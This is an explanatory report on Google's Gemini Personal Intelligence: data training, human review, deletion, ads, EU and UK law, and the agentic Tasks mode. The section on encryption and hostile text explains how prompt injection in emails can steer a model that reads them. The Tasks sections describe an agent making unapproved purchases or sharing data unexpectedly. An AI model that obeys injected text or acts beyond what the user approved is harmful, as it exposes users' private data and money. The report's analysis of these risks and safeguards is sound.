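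Google has not said on its help pages which ε it uses or what it counts as one record. If each chat is a record with an ε of 1, and the father's illness comes up in ten chats, the guarantee for all ten together is only as strong as an ε of 10. Google also has not said how much of the data gets this protection and how much goes through an ordinary filter.

### What Keep Activity controls

Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from training its AI models on future chats, unless the user sends feedback. But Personal Intelligence only works when Keep Activity is on, and Gemini doesn't personalize Temporary Chats, which Google doesn't train on either. So no setting lets someone ask Gemini about the sister's email and also keep that chat out of training. Deleting the chat afterwards helps only if Google hasn't already trained on it.

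Turning Keep Activity back on also restores Gemini's access to previously connected apps. Someone who turned it off to keep Gemini out of their email, then turned it back on later to save an unrelated chat, would give Gemini access to their email again. Disconnecting Workspace itself avoids this. Turning Keep Activity off doesn't stop Google from creating anonymized data from chats and using it to improve its services.

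The rules also depend on which version of Gemini the user asks, so the same email can fall under different terms. Google also offers Gemini inside Gmail, and its page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* lists separate privacy commitments for that version. Google warns on the same page that it may train models on data that passes to the Gemini app or to Search.

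For AI Mode, Google describes training in nearly the same words, but the saved copy goes into Search Services History instead of Gemini Apps Activity. The April version of its help page mentioned steps to reduce personal information but not differential privacy. The page also described no way to connect Gmail while opting out of training. People who objected could leave their apps unconnected or delete their history.

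### Who may read it

Human reviewers, including outside contractors, read a subset of chats. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. When a chat uses connected apps, reviewers may see prompts, responses, summaries, excerpts and inferences, and here too the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself. Before contractors see a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it, with the same exception for abuse or harm.

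Google doesn't say how large the subset is, so users can't tell how likely a reviewer is to read their chats. Suppose a user has 1,000 personalized chats in a year and Google picks chats for review at random. If it picks one in 1,000, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of that user's chats is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). If it picks one in 100,000, the chance is about 1%.

Photos have more protection than emails. Reviewers may see what Gemini inferred from a picture, but they don't see the picture unless the user sends feedback or Google is dealing with abuse or harm. In those two cases, they may also see some of the user's Gmail inbox, which is a reason to hesitate before pressing the thumbs-down button. Correcting Gemini in the conversation should avoid this exposure, because it doesn't send Google a feedback report.

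If Keep Activity is on, Google may use an uploaded picture itself to improve its services, with the help of reviewers. Uploading one picture instead of connecting Google Photos therefore exposes far less in total, but that picture has less protection than it would have had in the connected library.

O'Shei writes that Google promised in 2023 that reviewers would never see personal emails and documents, and has "quietly reversed" this for personal accounts. His post is from November 2026, but Google's help pages already allowed reviewers to see such data from AI Mode by April and from the Gemini app by June. He is right that users have less control over what enters a chat than when they had to name an app, because Gemini now chooses the emails. A casual question can bring up a message that the user has forgotten. But he overstates the risk when he calls every connected folder "an active privacy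 exposure", because in ordinary review only material that Gemini has processed can reach a reviewer.

Google tells people not to connect apps that contain confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Hardly anyone with 50,000 emails can follow this advice. They would have to check every message, and because the Workspace switch covers the whole mailbox, a single confidential email would mean leaving Workspace disconnected. Google acknowledges on the same help page that the data may concern race, religion or health.

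### What deletion removes

Google keeps the different copies for different lengths of time:

| Where the information is | How long Google keeps it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The original email in Gmail | Until the user deletes it | Delete it, though Gemini may take days to catch up |
| The chat in Gemini Apps Activity | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Delete the chat |
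| A chat that reviewers have read | Up to three years | Nothing |
| An AI Mode conversation in Search Services History | Depends on the user's settings | Delete the history |
| A model that Google trained on the chat | Google gives no limit | Delete the chat to prevent further training on it |

If the user deletes only the sister's email, the chat still contains the dinner time and perhaps the news about the father. If the user deletes the chat as well, Google can still keep a reviewed copy for up to three years, twice as long as it keeps chats by default. Google says it can't delete that copy with the rest of the history because the copy isn't linked to the account. So Google presumably couldn't find it for a user who asked, either.

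Disconnecting an app does not delete saved chats, so Google may continue to train on them. People who want to stop using Personal Intelligence and remove its traces also need to delete their history in both the Gemini app and AI Mode.

Gemini's inferences about a user are harder to find than the user's emails. For example, searching the chat history for "hospital" won't find a note that "the user's father is unwell". Google offers some users a memory summary, a page where they can read, correct and delete the information Gemini has about them. They can open it by asking Gemini, "What do you know about me?"

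### Advertising

Google says it does not use Gemini app chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if this changes. But when a user adds a product to Google's shopping basket from Gemini, the order data goes to Google Wallet, and Google may use that data for ads, depending on the user's settings.

The rules for AI Mode changed on October 16, 2026. According to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026), Google said in June 2017 that it would stop using the content of consumer Gmail to personalize ads, and in May 2021 that it never used content from Gmail, Photos or Drive for advertising. The new privacy policy makes an exception for people who choose to share this data with another Google service that supports personalized ads. Android Authority spotted the change first, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole*.

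*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by a community based in Taiwan, gives the fullest account. It reports that users can give both Search and Gemini access to their data, but that the policy names only Search as a service that may use it to personalize ads. This is consistent with what Google says about the Gemini app. In *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, Shah (2026) warned everyone who had turned on Personal Intelligence that their data could now affect the ads they see. That warning seems too broad, since it includes people who have connected Gmail only to the Gemini app.

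Google responded that connecting apps is "entirely opt-in" and that it would not base ads "directly" on the inbox or photo library. As in the training promise, "directly" does not rule out indirect use. Google explains on its help page that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences to personalize results, and that the "same info may be used to show you ads". In Google's example, Search reads a hotel booking in an email and suggests things to do nearby. If an ad for a boat tour appeared beside those suggestions, Google could say it had used a summary of the booking and not the email, a difference few users would care about.

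Google also says advertisers can't access the inbox or photos, and that it doesn't personalize ads by sensitive categories such as religion, sexual orientation or health. The restriction on health ads should prevent an ad for a clinic from appearing after AI Mode reads the sister's email. But a booking at a hotel next to a cancer hospital is travel information, so an ad for a cheaper hotel on the same street might not count as a health ad.

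People who connected Gmail to AI Mode in January did opt in, as Google says, but its policy ruled out ads based on their email and photos until an exception was added nine months later. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* cites a report by The Verge that these users may now see such ads. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) suggests disconnecting the apps or turning off personalized recommendations, but either step also removes the personalized answers these users wanted.

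The connections Google promised for AI Mode in November could extend the exception's reach. The policy already covers Drive, although users could not yet connect it when the exception took effect. Connecting the Gemini app could bring Gemini chats into a service that shows personalized ads. Google does not appear to have said whether its promise about those chats would still apply.

### Does it matter that the data "already lives at Google"?

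Woodward argued that because the data "already lives at Google", users don't have to send it elsewhere to get personal answers. This is an advantage because if users gave another company's assistant access to the same mailbox, two companies could lose or misuse the data.

The argument covers the emails and photos but not what Gemini concludes from them. MindLounge considers those conclusions the real issue, and Google's own description supports this. Google says that, depending on the user's settings, it uses Photos data to infer interests, relationships and where the user has been, partly by matching the user's face with places and times. If Gemini infers from fifty photos that two people are a couple and saves that conclusion, Google has information that was not in any single photo.

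Combining weak clues can produce a strong conclusion. Suppose 1% of users are having a certain medical treatment. Photos taken near a clinic, a free afternoon every Tuesday in the calendar, and searches for bland food are each five times as common among these users as among everyone else. Any one of these clues raises the probability that a user is having the treatment from 1% to about 5%. All three together raise it to 56%, if the clues are independent.

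Google could have combined such records before 2026, but Personal Intelligence makes the result easier to use. Gemini can put its conclusion in a plain sentence, which Google may save, train on or show to a reviewer. Google's rule against unprompted assumptions about health should limit this inference, but Gemini could combine records in the same way to infer less protected facts, such as whether someone is about to move house or change jobs. The conclusion may also be wrong, as with the parent whom Gemini mistakes for a golfer.

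Google acknowledges in its privacy notice that Gemini processes data about other people when it retrieves an email or photo for a user. Google asks the user to opt in, but it doesn't ask the people who wrote the emails or appear in the photos, such as the sister and father. The sister can delete the message from her own account but not from her sibling's chat history.

Critics also doubt that the user's own consent means much. Tech Policy Press' *Google's new era for AI search may threaten democracy* calls for policy to address "the gap between opt-in and informed choice", and warns that experimental features tend to become defaults. In late October, Google still described connecting apps as opt-in, though soon afterwards it promoted the feature with a pop-up in AI Mode. The concern about informed choice is better supported than the one about defaults, because to learn what may happen to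 the sister's email, a user has to read a privacy notice and a help page for the Gemini app, a help page for AI Mode, and a privacy policy that changed in October.

The Taiwanese account reports that a search for reactions to the advertising change from advocacy groups and data protection authorities had found none by November 1.

### Encryption and hostile text

Venkatachary writes that Google encrypts stored user data by default. When data moves between Google's systems, the company's services use Application Layer Transport Security to verify each other's identity and encrypt what they exchange. Someone who stole a disk from a data center, or intercepted traffic between two data centers, could not read the data without the right key.

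These measures do not hide the data from Google. Gemini has to read the sister's email to answer the question, so Google's systems must be able to decrypt it. Google can therefore use the text for training or review, or hand it over in response to a valid legal request. Encryption also does not protect against someone who gets into the account or picks up an unlocked phone. Personal Intelligence may make this worse, because the intruder can ask Gemini a question instead of searching through years of email. A strong password and a second sign-in step matter more once the apps are connected.

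Prompt injection is a different risk, in which a model treats text in an email, web page or file as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to take instructions only from the user, which makes it strongly inclined to do so but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Email is especially exposed because anyone who knows a person's address can send them a message. Connecting more apps increases the potential harm, because the model that reads a stranger's message can also retrieve the user's private photos and documents.

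In his one sentence on Google's defenses, Venkatachary writes that the company has worked to "increase resistance to prompt injections" and has improved protection against misuse through cyberattacks. He does not describe the methods or report how often they fail. Google may have good reason to keep the methods secret, because details could help attackers. Publishing a failure rate would reveal much less, but the rate should come from tests in which the testers adapted their attacks to the defenses, because a system that blocks every known attack may still fail against a new one.

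The possible damage depends on what Gemini can do after it reads the hostile text. If it can only answer questions, the most likely harm is a false or misleading answer, which the user may notice. The danger is greater if Gemini can also send messages or spend money. Google warns in its privacy notice that Gemini can make mistakes such as buying something or sharing a user's data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely.

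## Why can people in some countries not use it in the Gemini app?

Google does not offer Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. More than 750 million people live in these countries. Google has not said why it excludes them. Reporters tend to attribute this to regulation, and the EU has a rule that closely fits this feature. But that rule does not apply in the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria, so it can't be the whole explanation.

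### From American subscribers to most of the world

Woodward wrote in January that Google was starting with paying subscribers in the United States to learn from a limited group. On March 17, Google began extending the feature to Americans who use the Gemini app for free. Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users* reported that they would get it over the coming weeks, with other countries to follow.

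Paying subscribers in most other countries got Personal Intelligence in mid-April. By then it worked in every language Gemini supports and on the cheaper AI Plus plan, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026). Google promised it to free users abroad "in the next few weeks", and repeated the promise in *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World*. It is unclear when Google kept that promise. Google's main availability page doesn't mention a subscription, but the Indian version still lists one as a requirement. Neither page has a date, so the Indian one may be old.

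The list of excluded countries used to be longer. Android Authority named only the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, but ten days later a footnote in *Gemini Drops* (2026), Google's monthly summary of new features, also listed South Korea, Australia and Nigeria. Australia got Personal Intelligence on May 13, according to *Big Google Change to Affect Millions as New AI Launches in Australia* (2026).

South Korea is also no longer on the list, which now names only the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, so eligible Koreans should have access. Google does not appear to have announced a launch date there. 정 (2026) reported in *구글, 개인 AI 에이전트 '제미나이 스파크' 韓 출시* that Gemini Spark, an assistant that carries out tasks in the background and can work with Gmail, launched in South Korea on July 30. Spark is a different product, so its launch is only supporting evidence that Koreans can use Personal Intelligence.

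Nothing appears to have changed for the four excluded places by early December. On December 3, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported that Google had released Tasks, the successor to Spark, in 184 more markets, none of them in Europe. Woodward wrote that Google was "hoping to enable it for Europe next", referring to Tasks, not Personal Intelligence. But Tasks can make purchases and call businesses as well as read a calendar, while Personal Intelligence mostly answers questions. If Google thinks it can release Tasks in Europe, the obstacles to releasing Personal Intelligence there are probably not permanent.

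### Who blames regulation

Google gave no reason for the exclusions in its October announcement or on its availability page. *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* (Constantin, 2026) noted in September that Google had also blocked Spark in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK without explanation. The legal explanation comes from journalists. *Android Auto just got more intelligent* (Hall, 2026) attributed the limits in some countries to "regulatory hurdles" when Personal Intelligence reached Google's software for car screens in October. Simons wrote that Tasks was missing from Europe "ostensibly due to privacy regulations", which sounds like a guess.

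The guess is reasonable, because these places have strict laws and Google has reason to be careful with a feature that reads people's email. But Google could also lack the staff to adapt the product, or be waiting to see how regulators treat a competitor.

### The EU's limit on combining data

The most relevant rule is Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. Suppose a user in Dublin asks the Gemini app what to cook for a friend. Gemini finds a Gmail message in which the friend mentions having celiac disease, many ramen videos in the user's YouTube history, and recent searches for pressure cookers in their Search history. It suggests a pressure-cooker ramen with rice noodles, which are safe for the friend.

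The DMA applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", which have included Google's parent company, Alphabet, since September 2023. How the rule applies depends on which of the company's services the Commission has listed as "core platform services". The 2023 list includes Search, YouTube, Maps, Shopping, Play, Chrome, Android and Google's advertising services. It does not include Gmail, Google Photos or the Gemini app. The Commission left Gmail out because it accepted Alphabet's argument that Gmail isn't an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

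Without the user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a core platform service with personal data from any of its other services, listed or not, or use that data in a separate service. The ramen suggestion does both. Gemini combines the YouTube and Search histories with an email by putting them in the same context window. Even if Gemini had not used the email, it would still have used YouTube data in another product.

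The user can permit this, but only through a specific choice that meets the EU's standard for consent. The DMA and its explanatory recitals set out what such a choice must offer. Google's setup in the United States would meet much of this standard:

| What the user must get | What Google offers in the United States |
|---|---|
| No combining until they agree | The feature is off by default |
| Refusing is as easy as agreeing | "Connect all" and "Don't connect" are options in the same setup step |
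| An equivalent, less personalized service if they refuse | The Gemini app works without connected apps |
| A specific choice | Four switches, but Search, Maps and Shopping share one |
| Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing | Each switch can be turned off, though details remain in old chats |
| No repeat request for the same purpose within a year of a refusal | Google hasn't said how often it repeats the invitation |

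The fourth row could require a redesign, because a single switch doesn't let someone in Dublin share their searches with Gemini but not the places they have saved in Maps. The last row would limit how hard Google could promote the feature. If a user refused in January, Google could not ask again for the same purpose until the following January.

Google already asks people in the EU which of its listed services may share data with each other. A user who has unlinked YouTube has refused the sharing that the ramen answer depends on, so Gemini would have to leave the videos out or get new, specific consent. Someone who left everything linked in 2024 agreed before Personal Intelligence existed and probably wasn't thinking of a chatbot.

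Training is a bigger problem than the switches, because users can't have personalized chats without letting Google train on them. If the ramen answer contains details from YouTube and Gmail, training on it arguably uses the combined data for a second purpose, which would need its own consent. Ordinary data protection law sometimes lets companies use data without consent if they can show a "legitimate interest", but the DMA does not let gatekeepers rely on that to combine data. Google would therefore have to separate personalization from training, which means changing how the product works as well as its consent screen.

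The Commission has shown that it will enforce this rule. In April 2025, it fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either let it combine their data for advertising or pay for a subscription. The Commission objected that Meta offered no equivalent service that used less of their data. Google's opt-in is much better in this respect, because people who decline keep the ordinary Gemini app at no extra cost. Still, fines under the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $40 billion for Alphabet, based on revenue of about $400 billion.

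The rule on combining data doesn't fully explain Google's decision, even within the EU. A request that used only Gmail and Photos would involve no data from a listed service, so the rule would not apply unless the Commission treated the Gemini app as part of one. AI Mode launched in the United States with just those two connections. Google could have offered the same pair to Gemini users in the EU, but it hasn't. It is unclear whether the AI Mode version is available there. One possible reason is that national authorities have rules too. In 2023, Google committed to Germany's competition authority that it would give users a choice before combining data from more than 25 services that the DMA rule did not cover, including Gmail.

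Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) reported that in July the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android as Gemini by June 2027, and to share anonymized search data with competitors by the end of 2026. Neither of these newer orders would stop Gemini from reading a consenting user's mail.

### What data protection law adds

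The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the EEA, covers Gmail and Photos as fully as Search. It requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. If that basis is consent, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A person who taps "Connect all" has clearly agreed to something, but it is less certain that they were informed, because Google spreads the details of training and human review across several pages.

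Companies must also state why they are collecting data and not reuse it for incompatible purposes. Google keeps a YouTube history partly to recommend videos, and using that history to help plan dinner is a different purpose. New consent would allow Google to use the user's own data this way, provided that Google describes the new purpose clearly enough. A broad description such as "helping you with anything" would suit an assistant, but it is hardly specific.

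The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Google would normally need explicit consent to process it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals these things only indirectly, so a year of emailed receipts for gluten-free bread might qualify. Google's rule against unprompted assumptions about health would help, but it only limits what Gemini infers or raises, while the GDPR covers any processing, including a search that merely retrieves those emails.

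In the Dublin example, the sensitive fact is about the friend, who hasn't consented, and the user can't consent on the friend's behalf. For ordinary details, such as the friend's arrival time, Google could probably rely on its legitimate interest in answering the user, as long as the friend's interests don't outweigh it. But legitimate interest is not enough for a medical condition. The GDPR lists other exceptions, such as one for facts that a person has obviously made public, but telling a dinner host about a condition in a private email doesn't make it public.

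Photos raise the same difficulty, because a user must turn on Face Groups to connect them. Under the GDPR, an ordinary picture of a friend is not automatically sensitive, but data that software extracts from a face to identify someone is. If a user's photo library shows 200 people, at most one of them, the user, has gone through Google's setup screen to connect it. Google also advertises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", so information about other people is part of the product's appeal.

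Taken literally, this argument would also rule out ordinary Gmail, which has stored other people's medical news for two decades and lets users search it for words like "celiac". The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons, so users are free to search their own mail. Google is not exempt, but it can argue that it is only carrying out the user's instructions, as an email provider does. Google's argument is fairly strong when Gemini looks up one message and answers, but much weaker when Google trains a model on the answer or has a contractor review it, because Google does those things for its own purposes.

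A European version could therefore keep personalized chats out of training and human review unless the user agreed separately. This would answer the strongest objection under both the DMA and the GDPR. It would not settle the question of other people's faces, and Google would lose examples it uses to improve the product.

### Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed some details. Its requirements for consent, purpose and sensitive data remain close to the EU's, so the existing opt-in would have the same strengths and weaknesses in both places. The UK has no automatic ban on combining data, but its competition authority can write specific rules for companies it has designated. It designated Google's search business in October 2025, but left the Gemini assistant out of that decision.

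The legal explanation is weaker for Switzerland. Private companies there generally do not need consent to process personal data if they are open about the purpose and keep to it. Where consent is necessary, it must be explicit for sensitive data and for "high-risk profiling", meaning linking data in a way that reveals essential aspects of someone's personality. Personal Intelligence might well count as high-risk profiling, but a clear opt-in screen could satisfy the consent requirement for the user's own data. Switzerland also has no equivalent of the DMA. Google probably left Switzerland out because it plans releases for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK together, as it did with Spark.

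Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 resembles the GDPR, with similar rules on consent, purpose and sensitive data, so an opt-in that is good enough elsewhere should largely suffice there too. But Nigeria stands out for its enforcement. In 2024, its competition and consumer protection authority fined Meta $220 million, partly for sharing Nigerians' data without authorization. The case centered on WhatsApp's privacy policy and is closer to the DMA's rule than anything in the 2023 act is. The fine may have made Google cautious, but this is speculation, and no one at Google appears to have said so.

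Strict privacy law alone can't explain the list of excluded countries. Brazil modeled its data protection law closely on the GDPR, but Google does not exclude the country. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Google about 69 billion won in 2022 for failing to get proper consent to use people's online activity for personalized ads, yet Google excluded South Korea for at most a few months.

### What regulators have said

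No regulator appears to have commented publicly on Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, so there is no public evidence that an authority blocked it.

A regulator can delay a product without banning it, as happened with Bard, Gemini's former name. In June 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's lead regulator under the GDPR, said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard would protect personal data. Google postponed the EU launch, gave users more information and control, and released Bard there about a month later. Personal Intelligence reached most other countries in April, and Europeans are still waiting more than seven months later, so either the problem is harder this time or Google is in less of a hurry.

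## Can Gemini act on personal data as well as answer from it?

Gemini can act on personal data through Tasks, a mode of the Gemini app that can reply to emails, move calendar events, phone businesses and buy things. Most other Google products that use Personal Intelligence only answer questions. Daily Brief, a morning digest, provides information without the user having to ask.

The difference matters most when Gemini has misread the user's plans. Suppose the traveler in the Lisbon example is due to land at 5 p.m., but the airline emails that the flight will arrive at 10 p.m. The calendar shows dinner with a friend, Ana, at 8 p.m. Ana has since moved the dinner to the next evening by email, but the traveler never updated the calendar. Gemini relies on the calendar and concludes that the traveler will miss the dinner because of the delay.

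| Product | What it does | Personal data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Image creation in the Gemini app | Answers with a picture | Personal Intelligence |
| Saved data from Maps | Supplies facts for answers | Personal Intelligence |
| Google Wallet connection | Supplies facts for answers | A connected app |
| Android Auto | Answers in the car | Personal Intelligence |
| Gemini in Chrome | Answers, and can act on websites | Connected apps |
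| Daily Brief | Offers information | Connected apps |
| Gemini Spark, now Tasks | Offers information and acts | Personal Intelligence and connected apps |

### Answers in more places

In January, Personal Intelligence did not work with image generation. *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (Washenko, 2026) reported in late June that Google was extending it to images for most personal accounts in the United States. A parent who has connected Google Photos could presumably ask for a cartoon of the family without uploading a picture, and would see at once if Gemini drew the wrong child.

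Maps and Wallet add facts about places and purchases. The "Search services" switch covers saved Maps data, so the traveler could ask which of their saved restaurants in Lisbon are near the hotel. Google added the Wallet connection in mid-November. The new iPhone version of Wallet collects receipts, boarding passes and package tracking from Gmail and other Google apps, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*.

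Personal Intelligence reached Android Auto on October 20. Android Auto runs on a connected phone and uses the car's screen as a display, so Gemini uses the account and connected apps already chosen on that phone, with no separate setup in the car. The phone, and so the personal data, may belong to a passenger rather than the driver. Gemini may read an answer aloud to everyone in the car, and the driver can't safely open an email to check it.

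In all these products, the mistake about Ana does little harm. The traveler asks how the delay affects their plans, and Gemini answers that they will miss dinner. They remember that Ana moved the dinner and carry on. Even if they had forgotten, the worst likely result would be an unnecessary apology to Ana, who would correct them.

### Offering information unasked

Daily Brief gives users updates without a prompt. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced it in May for paying subscribers in the United States. Once a user opts in, Gemini gathers urgent updates from Gmail and upcoming events from Calendar, ranks them by the user's goals and suggests next steps. Users can rate a brief with a thumbs up or down to shape later ones. The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* (2026) reported that Daily Brief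 also draws on the user's task list and puts the most pressing items first. Google described Daily Brief as working across "connected apps" and did not mention Personal Intelligence by name.

Ranking a morning's mail requires more inference than looking up a flight, because few emails indicate how much they matter to the reader. A user can easily dismiss an unimportant item at the top of the brief, but will find it much harder to notice that Gemini left out an important one, particularly if they have stopped reading the inbox because the brief seems to cover it. Google does not appear to have published how often Gemini leaves out important emails.

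On the day of the flight, the brief might begin with the missed dinner and suggest looking for an earlier flight. The traveler was not thinking about Ana, so they may assume the problem is real and spend 20 minutes comparing flights before they remember her email. Even if they haven't bought anything, the mistake has now wasted more of their time than it did as an answer.

### Spark became Tasks

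Google announced Gemini Spark alongside Daily Brief. Spark is an agent, software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal. It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user locks the phone. Google's examples included checking card statements for new subscription fees and collecting deadlines from a school's emails. At first, only US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, which cost $100 a month, could try it.

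Tasks is the Spark agent under a new name. *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported that when Google added a "Task" button to the Gemini app's home screen in October, a message in the app called it "a new home for Spark". Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, described the change as Google playing down the Spark brand. Google had announced the agent five months before the button appeared, although Rijo dates the task mode from October.

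On November 17, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks was free in six countries (the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India). Google also introduced phone calls and card payments, starting in the United States. The expansion to 184 more markets followed in early December, and Simons reported that Woodward credited new Gemini models for it. Many of those markets already had some access, because Google had begun releasing Spark in most countries on June 17, though only to paying subscribers (Google, *What's new for Gemini Spark*, 2026). The December expansion presumably added the free version.

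Spark's connection to Personal Intelligence is clearer than Daily Brief's. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, which predates the name change, lists Personal Intelligence among the sources Spark can use, along with connected apps, past chats and location. The page also lists Spark as unavailable in the same countries as Personal Intelligence.

Spark can also propose an action without taking it, much like an item in Daily Brief. For example, Google suggests a standing instruction to notify the user when a flight is delayed and "propose an update to my itinerary". If the user writes "rebook me" instead, Spark has permission to act.

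### How Gemini carries out a task

Gemini sends requests to Google's own apps directly, in the background. In Calendar it can accept invitations and reschedule or cancel events. In Gmail it can draft, forward and reply, and in Drive it can edit, rename and delete files. Some outside companies, including OpenTable and Instacart, have built similar connections.

Many airlines and hotels presumably have no such connection, so Gemini has to use their websites. As long as the computer stays on, it can work in the user's Chrome browser, with access to every site the user is signed in to. It can also use a separate browser on Google's servers, which keeps running after the user closes the laptop but stops when a site asks for a sign-in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini chooses which sites to visit and may give them information from the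 user's connected apps, such as Workspace.

On some Android phones, Gemini can also act by tapping and scrolling through an app as a person would. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) lists the United Kingdom among the places where this works on the Pixel 10, although neither Tasks nor Personal Intelligence is available there. Google can evidently release an agent that operates apps without also giving it access to a user's mail and photos.

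Finally, Gemini can make phone calls. When the check engine light came on in Woodward's Honda minivan, the same one he took to the tire shop in January, he asked Gemini to book an early Friday appointment at one of the two nearest dealerships. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini found the dealerships in Google Maps, called both at once, told them it was an AI, waited on hold, booked a time and added it to his calendar, all in under five minutes. Calling does not work in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

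Steele (2026) notes in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that businesses can opt out of Gemini's calls, and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform. Travelers on a delayed United flight might have to switch flights themselves, even if Gemini has found the best alternative.

### What needs the user's approval

In May, Google said it had designed Spark to ask before "high-stakes actions" such as spending money or sending emails. The August help page and the November coverage give more detail:

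| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Searching mail or writing a draft | Google mentions none |
| Sending a message or submitting a web form | Gemini should ask first |
| Buying something | Gemini should ask first, and the user can set a spending cap |
| Editing a shared document | The user has to review and confirm the edits |
| Browsing the web for a task | Gemini should ask first |
| Signing in with a saved password | Gemini needs the user's permission |

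The help page also lists "modifying your data" among the actions that need confirmation, which should cover canceling a calendar event or deleting a file. But Google says only that Gemini asks before "certain actions" and that its safeguards do not guarantee protection. It warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action. Some changes therefore go through without approval. Google advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

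An appointment also commits the user, even if it costs nothing at first. Gemini apparently chose the time for Woodward's appointment and booked it without checking with him again. He had approved the booking in advance, since his request named the day and his calendar showed when he was free. Approving a booking this way works only if the calendar is right, and the calendar in the Lisbon example is wrong.

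Users can stop a running task, pause a schedule or turn the agent off. Turning the agent off only pauses schedules, and they resume automatically when the user turns it back on. A traveler who wrote "rebook me if my flight is delayed" for one trip would need to delete that instruction afterward to keep it from resuming.

Google also runs each user's tasks in a virtual machine, a simulated computer not shared with other accounts, and filters for prompt injection. These defenses are meant to stop attackers, so they can't help with the dinner, where there is no attacker and Gemini is following its instructions.

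### What the mistake about Ana could cost

Suppose the traveler has told Gemini to fix any plans that a delay disrupts. It finds a €180 flight that lands at 6 p.m., in time for a dinner that has been moved to another date. If Gemini bought the ticket without asking, the traveler might not get the money back. Many airlines also cancel the rest of a booking when a passenger misses the first flight, so the traveler could lose the flight home. If Gemini instead emailed Ana to cancel, she might think the traveler meant the new date and give up the table.

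If purchases require approval, Gemini should ask the traveler before buying the ticket. The traveler knows their flight is delayed, so a request to book an earlier flight looks sensible. If the request doesn't mention the dinner, they have little reason to think of Ana's email. Approval works well against actions that look wrong, such as buying a ticket to Madrid, but less well against reasonable actions based on a false belief.

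A simple calculation shows how much more accurate Gemini has to be before it acts. Let p be the probability that it has misread the plans, B the value of its help when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. On average, the help is worth having if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which means:

p < B / (B + L)

With made-up values for the Lisbon trip, the highest error rate that is still worthwhile falls as the loss grows:

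| What Gemini does | B | L | Highest worthwhile error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | €1 | €1 | 50% |
| Suggests an earlier flight in the morning brief | €2 | €6 | 25% |
| Buys the ticket without asking | €20 | €180 | 10% |
| Buys it after an approval that catches 80% of mistakes | €20 | €36 | 36% |

In the last row, a fifth of the mistakes get through, so the average loss is a fifth of €180. This result depends heavily on the traveler catching the other 80%. For a traveler who approves everything without reading it, the limit is 10% again.

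Ana's dinner plans changed over time, and Gemini 3 Flash did worst on changing facts like these in the tests by Brown and colleagues. The free version of Tasks uses a much newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which may do better. But if Gemini still misread changed plans a quarter of the time, letting it buy things without approval would lose money on average. Its purchases would still be worthwhile if the user checked each one carefully before approving it.

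### What testers found

Google does not appear to have published a success rate for Spark or Tasks. Woodward wrote in November that the company had tested tasks extensively but had not eliminated all mistakes. He used almost the same words about Personal Intelligence in January.

Jay Peters of The Verge ran the most informative trial of personal data, which 9to5Mac's *Google delivering on Gemini promises means Apple Intelligence can do the same* (2026) recounts. In May, he asked Spark to draft an email to his wife with their average monthly grocery spending in 2026. He did not give her name, and their budget spreadsheet did not have "budget" in its file name. Spark found her address and the spreadsheet, worked out the average and put a draft in Gmail. The draft used her first name, which isn't in her email address, and a sign-off that the couple use only with each other. Peters was "floored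 by the results", though he found them imperfect across his tests.

The average in that draft was flawed because Spark included May, which wasn't over. If the couple had spent $800 in each of the first four months and $500 so far in May, the average would be $740 instead of $800. Peters noticed that the data was incomplete. Since Spark had only written a draft, he could have corrected the figure before his wife saw it.

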